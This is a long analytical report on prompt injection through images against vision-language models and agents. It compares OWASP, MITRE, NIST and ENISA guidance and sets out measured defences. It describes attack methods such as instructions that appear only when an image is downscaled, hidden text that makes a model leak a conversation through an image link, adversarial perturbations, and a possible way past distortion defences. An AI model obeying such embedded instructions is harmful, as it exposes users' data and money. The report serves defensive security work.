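Attackers can also use images to extract data. In one of OWASP's 2025 scenarios, a model summarises a web page containing a hidden instruction. The instruction makes the model insert a link to an image, and loading that image sends the private conversation to the attacker's server. A developer who inspects only uploaded images would miss this attack.

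The Unbounded Consumption entry has a more specific remedy. According to Invicti, multimodal requests, among other things, multiply the cost of a single input, and the entry calls for token-based cost controls and spending caps. A limit on the number of requests would count a 256-patch image the same as an 82,000-patch image.

In its guidance on Hidden Context Exposure, OWASP advises developers to assume that an attacker can discover anything in the hidden context. Developers could defeat Chen and colleagues' extraction attack by removing private facts from the system prompt, without having to detect a hostile image.

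The edition's central advice to developers is to design the system around the model so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled, instead of trying to build a model that can't be fooled. Dave Hayes of the identity-management company FusionAuth, quoted in a ReversingLabs article on the list, argues that this makes an unpredictable problem manageable. Nobody can guarantee what the model will do, but ordinary software can strictly enforce what it has permission to do. An access limit works equally well against an instruction in an image, an audio clip or an email, so OWASP can cover new media without adding a control for each.

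Access limits help less when the attacker wants the application to do its normal job badly. The receipt assistant needs permission to file claims, and a restaurant that inflates a total misuses that permission. A spending limit caps the loss on each claim but doesn't prevent it. The advice under Misinformation is more useful here. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP recommends grounding outputs in authoritative, current sources and verifying claims before acting on them. The company could compare the total with its own record of the card payment, which a line printed on the receipt can't change.

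Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that he agrees with OWASP's advice in principle but expects the industry to misread it as a call for more approval steps. He argues that an agent behaves differently on every run, so nobody can inspect and approve its behaviour in advance, and that teams should invest in detecting failures quickly and correcting their causes. His criticism is fair for generic approval prompts, which people soon learn to click through, but it applies less to comparing one number with a card record, which doesn't require anyone to predict what the agent will do.

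### How prompt injection came first

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement alone. For 2026 the project's leaders also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. They built classifiers to read the records, 6,639 of which (86%) had enough detail to categorize. Steve Wilson, the project's founder and co-chair, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence the ranking.

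The vote still counts for three-quarters of the result and the incidents for one quarter:

final score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents

The leaders gave the incidents less weight so that a single noisy year of data could not override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They considered a weight of one quarter enough to move an entry when the vote and the incident record disagreed widely. Misinformation, for example, ranked near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record, and it rose two places.

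Prompt injection came first in the vote, but on incidents alone it would have dropped out of the top ten. The published weights don't fully explain why it stayed first. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of the two ranks, prompt injection, at best eleventh by incidents, would have scored at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive Information Disclosure, on which Invicti reports that the vote and the incident data fully agree, would have scored about 2 and taken first place.

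OWASP may have weighted scores instead of ranks, so a large lead in the vote could offset a low score in the incident data. The project's leaders may also have relied on their interpretation of the low incident count, and Invicti describes that interpretation as the main reason the entry kept its place. Either way, the top position reflects practitioners' fears much more than the incidents counted. The entry covers prompt injection in every medium, so its position can't show how common attacks through images are.

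### Whether defences explain the low count

OWASP attributes the small number of publicly recorded incidents to what it calls a defence effect. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the list: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." On that view, the public count understates the danger because mature teams already spend money defending against it.

The difficulty is that a low count has several possible causes. A simplified model of the number of attacks that end up in OWASP's prompt injection category is

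N = A × s × r × c

where A is the number of attempted attacks, s is the share that succeed, r is the share of successes that reach a public database, and c is the share of those that the classifiers label as prompt injection. (Databases also contain flaws that researchers found without any victim, which this leaves out.) The defence effect is a claim that s is small. But 100,000 attempts with a success rate of 0.1% produce 100 successes, and so do 200 attempts with a success rate of 50%. The count alone can't distinguish a well-defended field from one that few people attack.

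There is some evidence that attacks succeed less often. Anthropic's published results improved considerably between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, and plain instructions in images rarely worked on the newest models that Chen and colleagues tested. But Wilson himself said that attackers are improving injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, the low count would have to be explained by controls around the model, not by better models. Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel, a researcher with OWASP, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a security conference in June.

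Defences are an even less convincing explanation for the lack of recorded attacks when the attacks use images. If cross-modal injection is "mostly undefended", as Invicti puts it, defences can't explain it. A better explanation is that image attacks are rare, because attackers can usually get by with text. Rarity is a less persuasive explanation for prompt injection as a whole, since text attacks take almost no effort to try.

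Poor reporting probably contributes in both cases. Vulnerability databases suit flaws like those in vLLM, where a particular range of versions has a defect and a later version fixes it. Some injections fit that pattern, such as CVE-2024-5184, a flaw in an AI email assistant that OWASP uses as an example in its 2025 entry. An attack on one company's private expense system through a malicious receipt doesn't fit, because there is no public product to patch. The company also has no obvious reason to tell anyone about the attack, and may not know it happened if the stored upload looks harmless.

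Some injections that people did report could also have been filed under other labels. OWASP defines Excessive Agency as damaging actions in response to "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated" output. Where an attacker manipulated the output, the incident may also have been a prompt injection. The calendar demonstration would fit Excessive Agency, Sensitive Information Disclosure and Prompt Injection equally well. If the classifiers gave each incident a single label based on the damage, many injections would have ended up in the first two categories. Both ranked high, and the incident data supported their positions, which is consistent with such labeling but doesn't prove it.

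Advait Patel, who created the OWASP project DockSec, accepts the defence effect but also points out that the vote measures what practitioners worry about, while the incident data measure what has caused harm. To settle the matter, companies would need to count blocked attacks as well as successful ones, and record each incident's cause separately from its consequence. Until they do, OWASP's explanation is a reasonable guess about text attacks but a poor one about images.

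### Logging and odd inputs in the AI Exchange

OWASP's *AI Exchange* gives more detailed advice over 384 pages. OWASP says it shaped ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security, and the draft security standard for the EU's AI Act, so its recommendations may eventually reach auditors through those documents.

OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* covers attacks on models already in use. It separates evasion, which means getting past a model's decisions, from prompt injection, which means manipulating a generative system's behaviour. The traditional literature classes adversarial perturbations as evasion, where they make a classifier choose the wrong label. But Yang and colleagues used them to make vision-language models carry out a different task, which is also prompt injection. The AI Exchange has separate controls for the two threats, so the receipt assistant's developer would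 need to read both sets.

The AI Exchange's advice on logging comes closest to addressing the preprocessing problems described earlier. The details it lists for possible logging include the content of the input, the preprocessing steps and any detection signals. For a photo of a receipt, a useful entry might record that the server rotated the image by 90 degrees, blended it onto a white background and reduced its width from 4,000 to 1,000 pixels, along with the name and version of the scaling library. An investigator with that entry and the original upload could repeat the steps and see what the model received. The library and version matter because libraries implement the same scaling method differently.

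An auditor could test such a log by choosing an old claim and trying to use the log to reconstruct the image the model received. But the AI Exchange lists preprocessing steps as something a log "may" include, subject to legal, privacy and technical limits, so a company that omits these steps has not failed a requirement. Privacy is a real concern for receipts, which can show where an employee was and with whom, and more so for medical scans.

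The AI Exchange suggests signing a record that links hashes of the input, the output and the processing context, so that later tampering can be detected. This would show that nobody had changed the stored receipt after the claim. It couldn't be used to reconstruct an image that the company had deleted, because a hash identifies data without containing it. For agents with memory, the AI Exchange also recommends recording the source, writer and time of every change to that memory. An investigator could have used such a record to trace the altered file in the OpenClaw attack to a stranger's message.

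Another control, anomalous input handling, looks for inputs that differ from what the model normally receives. For images the AI Exchange recommends several measures of similarity. The simplest is the mean squared error between two images x and y, where N is the number of pixel values:

MSE(x, y) = (1/N) Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Other measures of the difference between two images include structural similarity, which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small areas, and perceptual loss, which compares the features a neural network extracts from each image.

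A rough calculation shows why perturbations are hard to detect with such measures. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255. Suppose two ordinary receipts differ at 5% of their pixels, with black in one where the other is white. Their mean squared error is 0.05 × 255², or about 3,250, which gives a root mean squared error of 57. A perturbation that changes every value by at most 8 has a root mean squared error of at most 8, so adding it to one receipt would leave the distance between the two at 49 to 65. The distances between genuine receipts probably vary by more than that, so a threshold strict enough to catch the perturbation would reject many honest claims.

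The AI Exchange describes anomaly detection as often ineffective against evasion, because attackers design their images to resemble normal input. It describes detection as more likely to work against adversarial patches, which alter one area heavily, and recommends comparing images area by area to find them. A malicious line printed on a receipt also occupies one area, but it may not stand out, because receipts contain many printed lines that differ from shop to shop.

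Rate limits slow down attackers who learn by trial and error. In the AI Exchange's example, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about a week at one query a minute. At that rate, the 1,600 queries that Chen and colleagues allowed would take about 27 hours. An attacker could avoid this modest delay by developing the image through a separate account with the model's provider, then sending the target only the finished image. The AI Exchange notes that rate limits don't affect attacks that need only one try, and that transfer attacks may need no queries to the target.

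It also acknowledges the limits of login controls, since an agent that has followed an injected instruction still passes every authentication check. Formal standards provide little help with these problems. According to the AI Exchange, ISO/IEC standards don't yet cover anomalous input handling, and ISO 27002, a widely used list of security controls, has no control for rate limiting of this kind. ISO 27002 covers logging and monitoring, but without details on attacks against AI.

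### What an auditor can test with the AISVS

The AISVS states security advice as requirements that an auditor can check. OWASP modelled it on its older standard for web applications, and version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters. One of them reads "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." An auditor can check this by comparing the dates on the credentials with the schedule. The standard provides technical checks and leaves governance and risk assessment to other frameworks, which refer to those checks.

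Several chapters are relevant to images, covering input validation (chapter 2), memory (chapter 8), agents (chapter 9), robustness against adversarial attacks (chapter 11), and logging and anomaly detection (chapter 12). A mixed-input attack on an agent could involve all five, so a review limited to input validation would be too narrow.

Each requirement has one of three levels:

| Level | Intended for | Example |
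|---|---|---|
| 1 | All AI applications, including internal tools and low-risk systems | An assistant that suggests captions for stock photos |
| 2 | Production systems, customer-facing AI and systems that process personal data | The receipt assistant |
| 3 | Critical infrastructure, safety-critical AI, high-value targets and regulated industries | A model that reads cancer scans |

The examples are illustrations, and the level a company chooses can depend on how it classifies its system. The receipt assistant handles personal data and moves money, and OWASP advises most production systems to aim for at least Level 2. A company that classified the assistant as an internal tool might still settle for Level 1.

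The draft chapter on input validation had a section on images, audio and other non-text inputs. Under one Level 2 requirement, auditors would verify that software checks images for adversarial perturbations or known attack patterns before the model uses them. If the software detected either, the system would have to block the input or limit what it could do. Another draft requirement called for detailed logs whenever this validation failed. A company that chose Level 1 wouldn't have needed this image check.

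Draft text is not binding in an audit, and OWASP warns that even released identifiers may change between versions. It recommends including the version when citing a requirement, as in v1.0-C9.4.3, and keeps the text of each release fixed. If a contract requires a supplier to meet "section 2.7" without naming a version, the reference could later point to a different requirement.

The draft requirement on perturbations also shows how hard it is to write a testable rule about hostile images. An auditor can confirm that a detector exists and that it blocks a known hostile image, but this gives little evidence that it would block a different one. A detector that caught all of 100 randomly chosen attacks could still plausibly miss up to about 3% of attacks of the same kind, and an adaptive attacker wouldn't choose at random. The AI Exchange's own doubts about detecting perturbations make a simple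 pass even less reassuring. A stricter rule would specify the set of test images, the share of hostile images the detector must catch, and the share of harmless images it may reject.

"Known attack patterns" is easier to test because the auditor can compile a list, though the list will go out of date. Alongside the standard, OWASP maintains a research wiki that gives audit steps for every requirement, rates the maturity of the available tools, and notes open research questions. The wiki is a sensible place to record that current technology can't yet meet a requirement. An auditor who uses it can report that a company has a detector, while noting that nobody yet knows how to build a dependable one.

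### Agents, and the catalogues of MITRE and NIST

The Top 10 for LLM Applications covers models used as components of applications. In December 2025, OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which covers models that use tools, carry memory between sessions and trigger events in other systems. Its first entry is Agent Goal Hijack, and its sixth is Memory and Context Poisoning. The attack on OpenClaw fits both entries, since an image redirected the agent and the altered file kept it redirected.

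OWASP considers the two lists complementary and says neither covers everything. A receipt assistant that only reads out a total falls under the older list. Once it can also file claims and remember which restaurants need no review, its developer needs both lists. The older list describes how an instruction in a hostile image reaches the model, and the agentic list helps with the consequences.

MITRE ATLAS gives attack techniques reference numbers so that different companies can describe an attack in the same way. OWASP's 2025 entry links to three: AML.T0051.000 for direct prompt injection, AML.T0051.001 for indirect injection, and AML.T0054 for jailbreaks. These techniques classify attacks by route or aim. If an incident report used only AML.T0051.001 for a receipt image containing malicious instructions, it would show that a third party supplied the content, but not that the content was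 an image or how preprocessing changed it. A security team that wants to count image attacks would therefore need to record the medium in a separate field.

MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, the CWE, describes the defect that makes an attack possible. The relevant entry is CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". "Neutralisation" traditionally means making hostile input harmless, as parameterised queries do for SQL. David C's essay for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains why that idea transfers badly to language models. The CWE number is a good label for a bug report, but developers don't have the kind of repair that "neutralisation" implies.

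NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST AI 100-2 (2025), separates predictive AI, such as classifiers, from generative AI. It puts evasion through small changes to an image under predictive AI and indirect prompt injection under generative AI. A vision-language model is open to both attacks, so a review that used only the generative AI part of the taxonomy could overlook evasion.

OWASP tries to make this collection of frameworks easier to use in its 2026 edition. The 2025 edition listed related frameworks under each risk, while the 2026 edition has a single appendix that maps all ten risks to nine frameworks, including ATLAS, the CWE, the agentic list and two NIST documents. The appendix also specifies the version of each framework, so that the references stay accurate when a framework changes. A compliance team can use the mapping to find the entries in other frameworks that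 apply to a receipt containing injected instructions, but the mapping adds no tests, so the team still has to write one that uses images.

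## Which side effects of image processing the guidance leaves out

A team that wants to test the receipt assistant with hostile images has to choose which ones to try, such as a picture that changes when the server shrinks it or one with a transparent layer. Guidance helps with that choice if it names these side effects or has a rule broad enough to include them. The comparison below uses these texts:

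- **Top 10 for LLM Applications, 2026 edition.** This is version 1.0, which OWASP dates 3 August 2026, as summarised by Invicti, Respan and the training company HackerDNA in *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*.
- **AI Exchange.** This is the full *Input threats* page of the OWASP AI Exchange as of 19 November 2026, without the rest of the guide.
- **AISVS.** This is OWASP's *AI Security Controls Inventory*, a draft appendix that lists the standard's controls.
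- **A government guideline.** This is *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, represented by six controls from its Annex C that the AI Exchange quotes.

The inventory doesn't match version 1.0 of OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*. It cites requirements in chapters 13 and 14, but version 1.0 has only 12 chapters. It also lists the rotation of agent credentials as requirement 9.4.4, which is 9.4.3 in version 1.0. A control may therefore be in the released standard but not in the inventory, or the other way around.

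In the table, "named" means the text mentions the side effect itself, and "covered by a general rule" means a broader rule about inputs would apply to it. Rules that only limit damage don't count, because they would fill every cell. "Not found" is used only for the AI Exchange page and the draft inventory. A dash means the summaries or quotations don't mention the subject, though the full document might.

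| Side effect | Top 10, 2026 | AI Exchange, *Input threats* | AISVS, draft inventory | ENISA, Annex C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downscaling | Covered by a general rule | Covered by a general rule | Covered by a general rule | Covered by a general rule |
| Transparency and colour | Covered by a general rule | Covered by a general rule | Covered by a general rule | Covered by a general rule |
| Metadata | Covered by a general rule | Named | Covered by a general rule | — |
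| Orientation | — | Covered by a general rule | Covered by a general rule | Covered by a general rule |
| Tiling and frame sampling | Covered by a general rule | Covered by a general rule | Covered by a general rule | — |
| OCR disagreeing with the model | — | Not found | Not found | — |
| Fetching by address | Named, for model output | Not found | Covered by a general rule | — |
| Caching | Named, as a data leak | Not found | Not found | — |
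| Processing cost | Named | Named | Named | — |

### Where the general rules fall short

The general rules in the table vary in strength. The draft AISVS has an entry for validating images, audio and files, which could cover every step from downscaling to frame sampling, but the inventory doesn't specify what to check. In the AI Exchange, the only rule that covers all of these steps is the optional one to log preprocessing, which helps investigators after an attack but doesn't prevent it.

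The AI Exchange does describe hidden text in images. In one example, an attacker writes a request for a secret key in small or low-contrast text in a screenshot, then uploads it to a helpdesk assistant. Because the text is already there at upload, a developer designing a test from this example would try faint lettering, but probably not an image whose lettering appears only after the server shrinks it. OWASP also advises removing invisible characters, such as white text on a white background. That works on a document file, which stores characters and their colours, but a photo contains only pixels.

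The guidance lists metadata as a place where an attacker can hide instructions. But a rotation tag can cause problems without containing any instructions. It is a number that some programs apply and others ignore, so two programs can process the same image in different orientations. A filter that searches metadata for suspicious wording would not catch it.

Processing load gets the most attention, but the limits OWASP lists can miss the memory needed to decode an image. The draft AISVS calls for limits on bytes and tokens. A plain white image of 20,000 by 20,000 pixels could pass both, because it can compress to about a megabyte and produces few patches once the server has shrunk it. Decoding it would still take 1.2 gigabytes of memory. Respan lists input size limits among the 2026 edition's controls but doesn't mention width and height.

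The gap on caching is less urgent than the missing rule about OCR, because a company may rely on an OCR filter as its main defence against text in images. The 2026 edition treats cache behaviour as a possible leak, since an attacker may learn from a fast reply that someone else has sent the same input. The vLLM flaw, which the developers have fixed, was different because the server could reuse a result for the wrong picture.

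### Whether the user, the filter and the model must receive the same pixels

Neither the AI Exchange page nor the draft inventory requires the user, the filter and the model to receive the same version of an image. The summaries of the 2026 Top 10 don't mention such a rule either. If *u* is the uploaded file, the requirement could be written as

D(u) = F(u) = P(u)

where D(u) is the picture the user sees, F(u) is the one the filter checks, and P(u) is the one the model receives. Hidden text revealed by scaling breaks the rule, and so do discarded transparency, an ignored rotation tag and a cached result for another image.

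Trail of Bits comes closest with its advice to show users a preview of the model's input, which would make D(u) equal to P(u), but that advice doesn't mention filters.

Some of the AI Exchange's advice could even cause the filter to check a different image from the one the model receives. OWASP recommends running detection as early as possible, for example when an application first retrieves data. This makes sense for text because it keeps hostile content away from components with weaker checks. With an image, the earliest point is usually before the server resizes it, so the filter would check the original and the model would receive the resized version. OWASP also suggests normalising an image's lighting or scale before measuring how unusual it is, which could create a third version of the image.

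OWASP covers the same problem in detail for text. Its AI Exchange tells developers to convert text to a standard form before searching it for blocked words, using a conversion that ignores the server's language settings. A server set to Turkish turns a capital "I" into a dotless "ı", so a filter may miss a blocked word that the model can still read. The page gives no similar advice about differences in how two image libraries treat a transparent pixel.

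OWASP has also written a precise test for filters that check a model's reply as it arrives in pieces. The filtered result should be the same as if the filter had checked the whole text at once, no matter how the software splits the reply. Tiles need a similar test, because a filter that runs OCR on each tile separately could miss a sentence that crosses the border between two tiles, while the model puts the halves together.

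The draft AISVS applies the principle to actions. One entry ties a person's approval to the exact details of an action, so that an attacker can't get approval for one thing and have the agent execute another. Under that rule, a manager who approves a £31 claim has not approved a £310 claim. The equivalent for images would tie an employee's approval of a receipt to the picture the model reads.

An auditor could test part of this by comparing hashes of the image at the filter and at the model. If the hashes differ, the filter checked a different image from the one the model received. The user's copy is harder to test because a phone may shrink the preview again to fit its screen, and few people would look through a dozen tiles. A workable rule might require the filter and the model to receive identical pixels, and the user's preview to be made from those pixels. Many agents run with nobody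 watching, and for them only the filter requirement helps.

Even if the preview matched the model's input pixel for pixel, an employee could miss faint lettering that the model follows. An adversarial perturbation would also get through, because it is present in every copy. The rule covers differences between copies, which account for a large share of the table but only part of the wider problem.

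### When a defence changes the image

The AI Exchange recommends distorting images to defeat adversarial perturbations. Noise, smoothing or JPEG compression can disturb the precise pixel values the attack depends on. ENISA's annex has a similar control, "Apply modifications on inputs". However, Trail of Bits showed that changing an image can reveal a hidden instruction.

The conflict is clearest in a procedure that OWASP suggests for keeping the model accurate. The application runs the model on the original image and on one or more distorted copies, then compares the outputs. If they differ strongly, it can use the output from the distorted copy and raise an alert. With one copy, the rule is

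use f(T(x)) if d(f(x), f(T(x))) > t, and f(x) otherwise

where x is the image, T is the distortion, f is the model, d measures the difference between two outputs, and t is a threshold. The rule assumes that the distorted copy is the safer one, but that depends on the attack:

| Image | Output from the original | Output from the distorted copy | Output the rule selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perturbation that the distortion destroys | The attacker's | Correct | Correct |
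| An instruction that the distortion reveals | Correct | The attacker's | The attacker's, perhaps with an alert |
| An instruction that earlier downscaling revealed and that survives the distortion | The attacker's | The attacker's | The attacker's, with no alert |

The second row describes a possible attack on this defence, not a documented one. Trail of Bits used downscaling, which isn't among the distortions OWASP lists. But smoothing, like downscaling, mixes neighbouring pixels, and Trail of Bits warns that these attacks aren't limited to the three scaling methods it studied. The third row needs no new technique and could happen whenever an application shrinks an upload before distorting it. OWASP doesn't specify the order.

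OWASP does not reconcile the two findings on its AI Exchange page. It acknowledges that distortion can make a model less accurate and that attackers can get around it, but does not mention that distortion could reveal an instruction. It puts the method under evasion and the general advice about hidden instructions under prompt injection. A developer could read both parts without noticing the conflict, even though one uploaded photo can carry either attack.

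The two pieces of advice are compatible if the application stops when the results from the two versions of an image differ. ScaleGuard, the detector from Zhao and colleagues, already rejects images on a similar basis. For a receipt, the application could compare the totals from both versions and send the claim to a person if they differ. Free text is harder to compare because a model may describe the same harmless picture in different words each time.

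Random distortions also complicate logging and previews. OWASP describes a method that picks a random set of changes for each image, which makes attacks harder to prepare. An investigator couldn't reconstruct the model's input from a log that records only "random distortion applied". The log would also need the exact settings used for that image, and any preview would have to use the same settings.

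### Older rules for fetching and decoding

Conventional security controls cover most of the ordinary software flaws in vLLM. The OWASP inventory includes several that would have helped:

| Flaw in vLLM | Control in the draft inventory | What the control would have done |
|---|---|---|
| An image address could lead to an internal host | Block network traffic by default and allow only approved destinations | Stopped the request, however vLLM interpreted the address |
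| An unprotected download routine could read local files | Give the process minimal permissions and enforce access rules in the operating system | Limited which files the attacker could read |
| A malformed video frame could run commands through FFmpeg | Scan dependencies and block releases with serious known flaws | Flagged the flaw once it was public, if the scanner looked inside OpenCV |

The network control is stronger than vLLM's list of permitted domains because it doesn't depend on two pieces of code parsing an address the same way.

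However, the inventory doesn't connect these controls to images. Its image entries cover validation, hidden data, perturbations and cross-modal attacks, while network restrictions and dependency scanning are in other categories. A machine-learning engineer who read only the image entries would learn to scan for perturbations but not to restrict where the server can fetch images from. The 2026 Top 10 has a similar gap in its summaries. Respan reports that the list covers server-side request forgery as a result of unsafe model output, but in vLLM the server made the forged request before the model produced any output.

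AI guidance can reasonably leave conventional flaws to conventional standards. OWASP describes the AISVS as extending its older web standard to threats specific to AI, and repeating every rule about file uploads would lengthen it without making it more useful. A company whose security team reviews every server would probably find these flaws anyway. The omission is more dangerous when a research team sets up its own model server and checks it only against AI guidance.

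Older standards also have gaps. OWASP notes that ISO 27002 has no control for rejecting inputs designed to exhaust a system's resources. However, an older term already covers mismatched pixels. GitLab's advisory classed vLLM's transparency error as an "Interpretation Conflict", a general term for two programs reading the same input differently. The same-pixels rule would apply that idea to images.

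### Listing channels or limiting damage

Some security specialists would object to filling in such a table because a list of channels is never complete. Trail of Bits suggests further research on voice systems, on files that are valid in more than one format, and on the flaws that enlarging an image can introduce, and each could add a row. A company could address every row in the current table and still be vulnerable to a later technique, since an attacker needs only one channel that the table omits.

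Long lists also make teams spend time proving that they have a control for each row, and they may lead an auditor to accept a detector that wouldn't stop a determined attacker. According to Respan, OWASP's project leaders had a related concern about the Top 10, so they put cross-modal attacks under Prompt Injection rather than split up the list with thin new categories for no gain.

The alternative is to assume that some attack will succeed and restrict what the model can do afterwards. The AI Exchange describes seven layers of protection against prompt injection, and five of them limit the damage:

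| Layer | What it does | Weakness that OWASP identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | A person approves selected critical actions | People tire of approving harmless actions |
| Automated oversight | Software looks for suspicious activity | It reacts only after the behaviour begins |
| The user's permissions | The agent gets no more access than the person it serves | People often have more access than the task needs |
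| The task's permissions | The agent gets only what its task requires | Developers may not know the task in advance |
| Permissions for the moment | The agent gets only what the current step requires | None given |

The last layer can include a rule that reduces an agent's permissions as soon as untrusted data arrives. In the calendar demonstration, such a rule could have removed the agent's ability to send email when the user uploaded the picture. This protection is broader than any list of image-processing steps can offer, because the attack would then have failed whether the instruction came from scaling, transparency or a method nobody has discovered yet.

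HackerDNA reports that the 2026 Top 10 also cites Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication as a check before deployment. Removing any one of the three closes off the most serious attacks, and a developer can do this without understanding image scaling. The case for limiting damage first is very strong for agents with powerful tools.

The guidance is much weaker when the answer itself does the harm. A model that reads cancer scans may have no tools and no way to contact the outside world. Such a model passes the trifecta check and has no permissions left to remove. Automated oversight may notice an agent that sends a thousand emails, but a false report of a healthy liver looks like any other report. The remaining safeguard is human oversight, but if radiologists recheck one scan in ten at random, they will catch only about one in ten of the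 false reports. To catch nearly all of them, they would have to read nearly every scan, and the model would save them little work.

Other applications have the same problem. If a hiring model scores a CV too highly, another candidate can miss out on an interview even though the model made no tool calls. A blind person who asks a phone to read a medicine label can't compare the answer with the picture, so a preview wouldn't help either. The receipt assistant is easier to protect because the company can check the total against a card payment. For a scan or a label, there may be no independent record of the correct answer.

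The strongest reason for guidance to address image processing is that these applications need some control over what the model receives. The guidance doesn't have to list every channel, because the same-pixels rule describes a property of the whole pipeline and would apply to a new resizing method or file format without a new row. This resolves much of the objection about incomplete lists, at least for attacks that depend on a mismatch.

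It would not have stopped the attack in the oncology study, where the misleading text could be part of the scan. Even if the radiologist, the filter and the model had received the same pixels, the model could still have reported a healthy organ.

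## How well the available defences work

An attack success rate is of little use for judging a defence without a second figure, such as the share of harmless images the defence rejects or the accuracy the model loses. A receipt assistant that rejected every receipt, for example, would stop every attack but be useless. A defence can act on the image before the model reads it, on the model itself, or on what the application does with the model's output.

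### Size limits and previews

An application can prevent downscaling from revealing hidden instructions by accepting only images that already fit the model's input size. This works only if no later step shrinks the images before they reach the model. A receipt assistant that rejects images more than 2,000 pixels wide gains little if the model provider then reduces the accepted images to 1,000.

Many phone photos would exceed such a limit, so the phone would have to shrink them before upload. Shrinking them could also reveal hidden text, but the employee would see that text if the app displayed the smaller picture. Trail of Bits points out that fixed image sizes are more common on phones and other small devices, so developers for those devices may be unable to avoid downscaling.

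A preview of the scaled image would show the user plain lettering that appears after scaling, but would not expose a perturbation or very faint text. Trail of Bits recommends both size limits and previews but gives no measurements of either, so it is unclear how often a preview would lead a user to cancel an upload.

### OCR and text filters

Li and Li (2026), in *MPIDetector*, built a simple OCR filter from a list of suspicious phrases. It caught 88.3% of hostile images and raised no false alarms. They mention 58 missed attacks, which implies about 496 hostile images, but they tested their own detector on 2,000, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Li and Li also warn that an attacker can get past a phrase list with synonyms, and that such a filter would block a harmless lecture slide about prompt injection.

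Chen and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to extract the text instead. They gave the target model both the extracted text and the original image, and compared this with several other simple defences. The figures are attack success rates for tool calls, over 100 tasks:

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| OCR text with injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
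| The same, plus a warning about instructions found only in the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Complete OCR text, labelled as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |
| System prompt: treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| System prompt: call tools only when the user's request requires it | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| JPEG compression at low quality | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving the resolution, then restoring the size | 4% | 25% | 57% |

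Removing the injection from the transcript had a limited effect on its own, probably because the model still received the picture. An OCR-first application would avoid that problem. The most consistent OCR defence labelled the text as untrusted without removing any of it, which suggests that the label mattered more than the filter. Chen and colleagues give no figures for how these defences affect answers to ordinary questions.

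OCR filters also miss attacks that contain no readable text. NVIDIA's picture puzzles, for example, produce an empty transcript, so a longer list of suspicious phrases wouldn't catch them.

A filter that checks the OCR transcript can also miss a perturbation. On a perturbed receipt, the OCR software may read the merchant, date and total correctly, so the filter approves an accurate, harmless transcript. But the vision encoder turns the same pixels into vectors that push the model towards the attacker's output. Heavier noise can also make the OCR software return gibberish, as Li and Li note, and a phrase list would let that through too.

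### Detectors that look at the whole image

A classifier can examine the picture itself. *WAInjectBench* (2025) compares five such detectors on 2,022 hostile and 948 harmless images from web pages:

| Detector | Hostile images caught | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked whether the image is malicious | 38.1% | 0.2% |
| LLaVA, a small open model, trained for the task | 20.8% | 9.3% |
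| JailGuard, which compares a model's answers to altered copies | 6.8% | 4.5% |
| A classifier using an image encoder's output | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| LLaVA without extra training | 0% | 0% |
| All five, with any one able to raise an alarm | 49.8% | 13.8% |
| All five, by majority vote | 1.2% | 0% |

The averages combine very different detection rates for different attacks. GPT-4o caught over 90% of the screenshots with hostile posts, and a similar share of those with hostile emails, messages and certain pop-ups. It caught none of the 500 WebInject screenshots, in which the attacker makes nearly invisible changes to a page's pixels. The five detectors together caught only 13% of those.

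False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. If a share *p* of images is hostile, and a detector catches a share *h* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of its alarms that are genuine is

hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a company receives 10,000 receipts a month, ten of which contain a prompt injection. At the rates in the table, the five detectors together would catch about five of the ten and flag about 1,380 harmless receipts, so roughly one alarm in 280 would be correct. GPT-4o alone would catch about four and flag about 21 harmless receipts, so roughly one alarm in six or seven would be correct. With GPT-4o alone, the company would miss about one more attack, but its staff would have over 1,300 fewer receipts to check. These rates come from tests on web pages, so a company would need to measure them on receipts before relying on them.

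How much disruption false alarms cause also depends on how the system responds to them. The OWASP AI Exchange warns that aggressive responses can disrupt legitimate use, and suggests matching the response to the certainty of the detection. It lists temporary human oversight as one alternative to stopping the system. If the system sends flagged receipts to a manager instead of rejecting them, 21 false alarms a month are a minor nuisance.

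Li and Li's own detector did much better on WebInject. They asked a vision-language model to examine an image's texture separately from its text, then check whether the two fitted together. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 499 of the 500 hostile screenshots. With a more general prompt, the detection rate fell to 66.2% for Gemini and to 10–12% for the two other models they tested.

Li and Li report no false alarms on images, but 1,000 of their 1,072 harmless images are photographs of yoga poses. The detector's instructions describe suspicious noise on web pages, so yoga photos are an easy test. Harmless pages with grainy photos, or creased receipts, would test it better. On text, where the harmless examples were closer to the hostile ones, the same model flagged 30 of 120 harmless examples. The instructions also list a greenish tint as a sign of attack, but a new attack could avoid that tint. A simpler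 detector that measured only visual noise flagged every harmless image in the test.

### Noise, recompression and repainting

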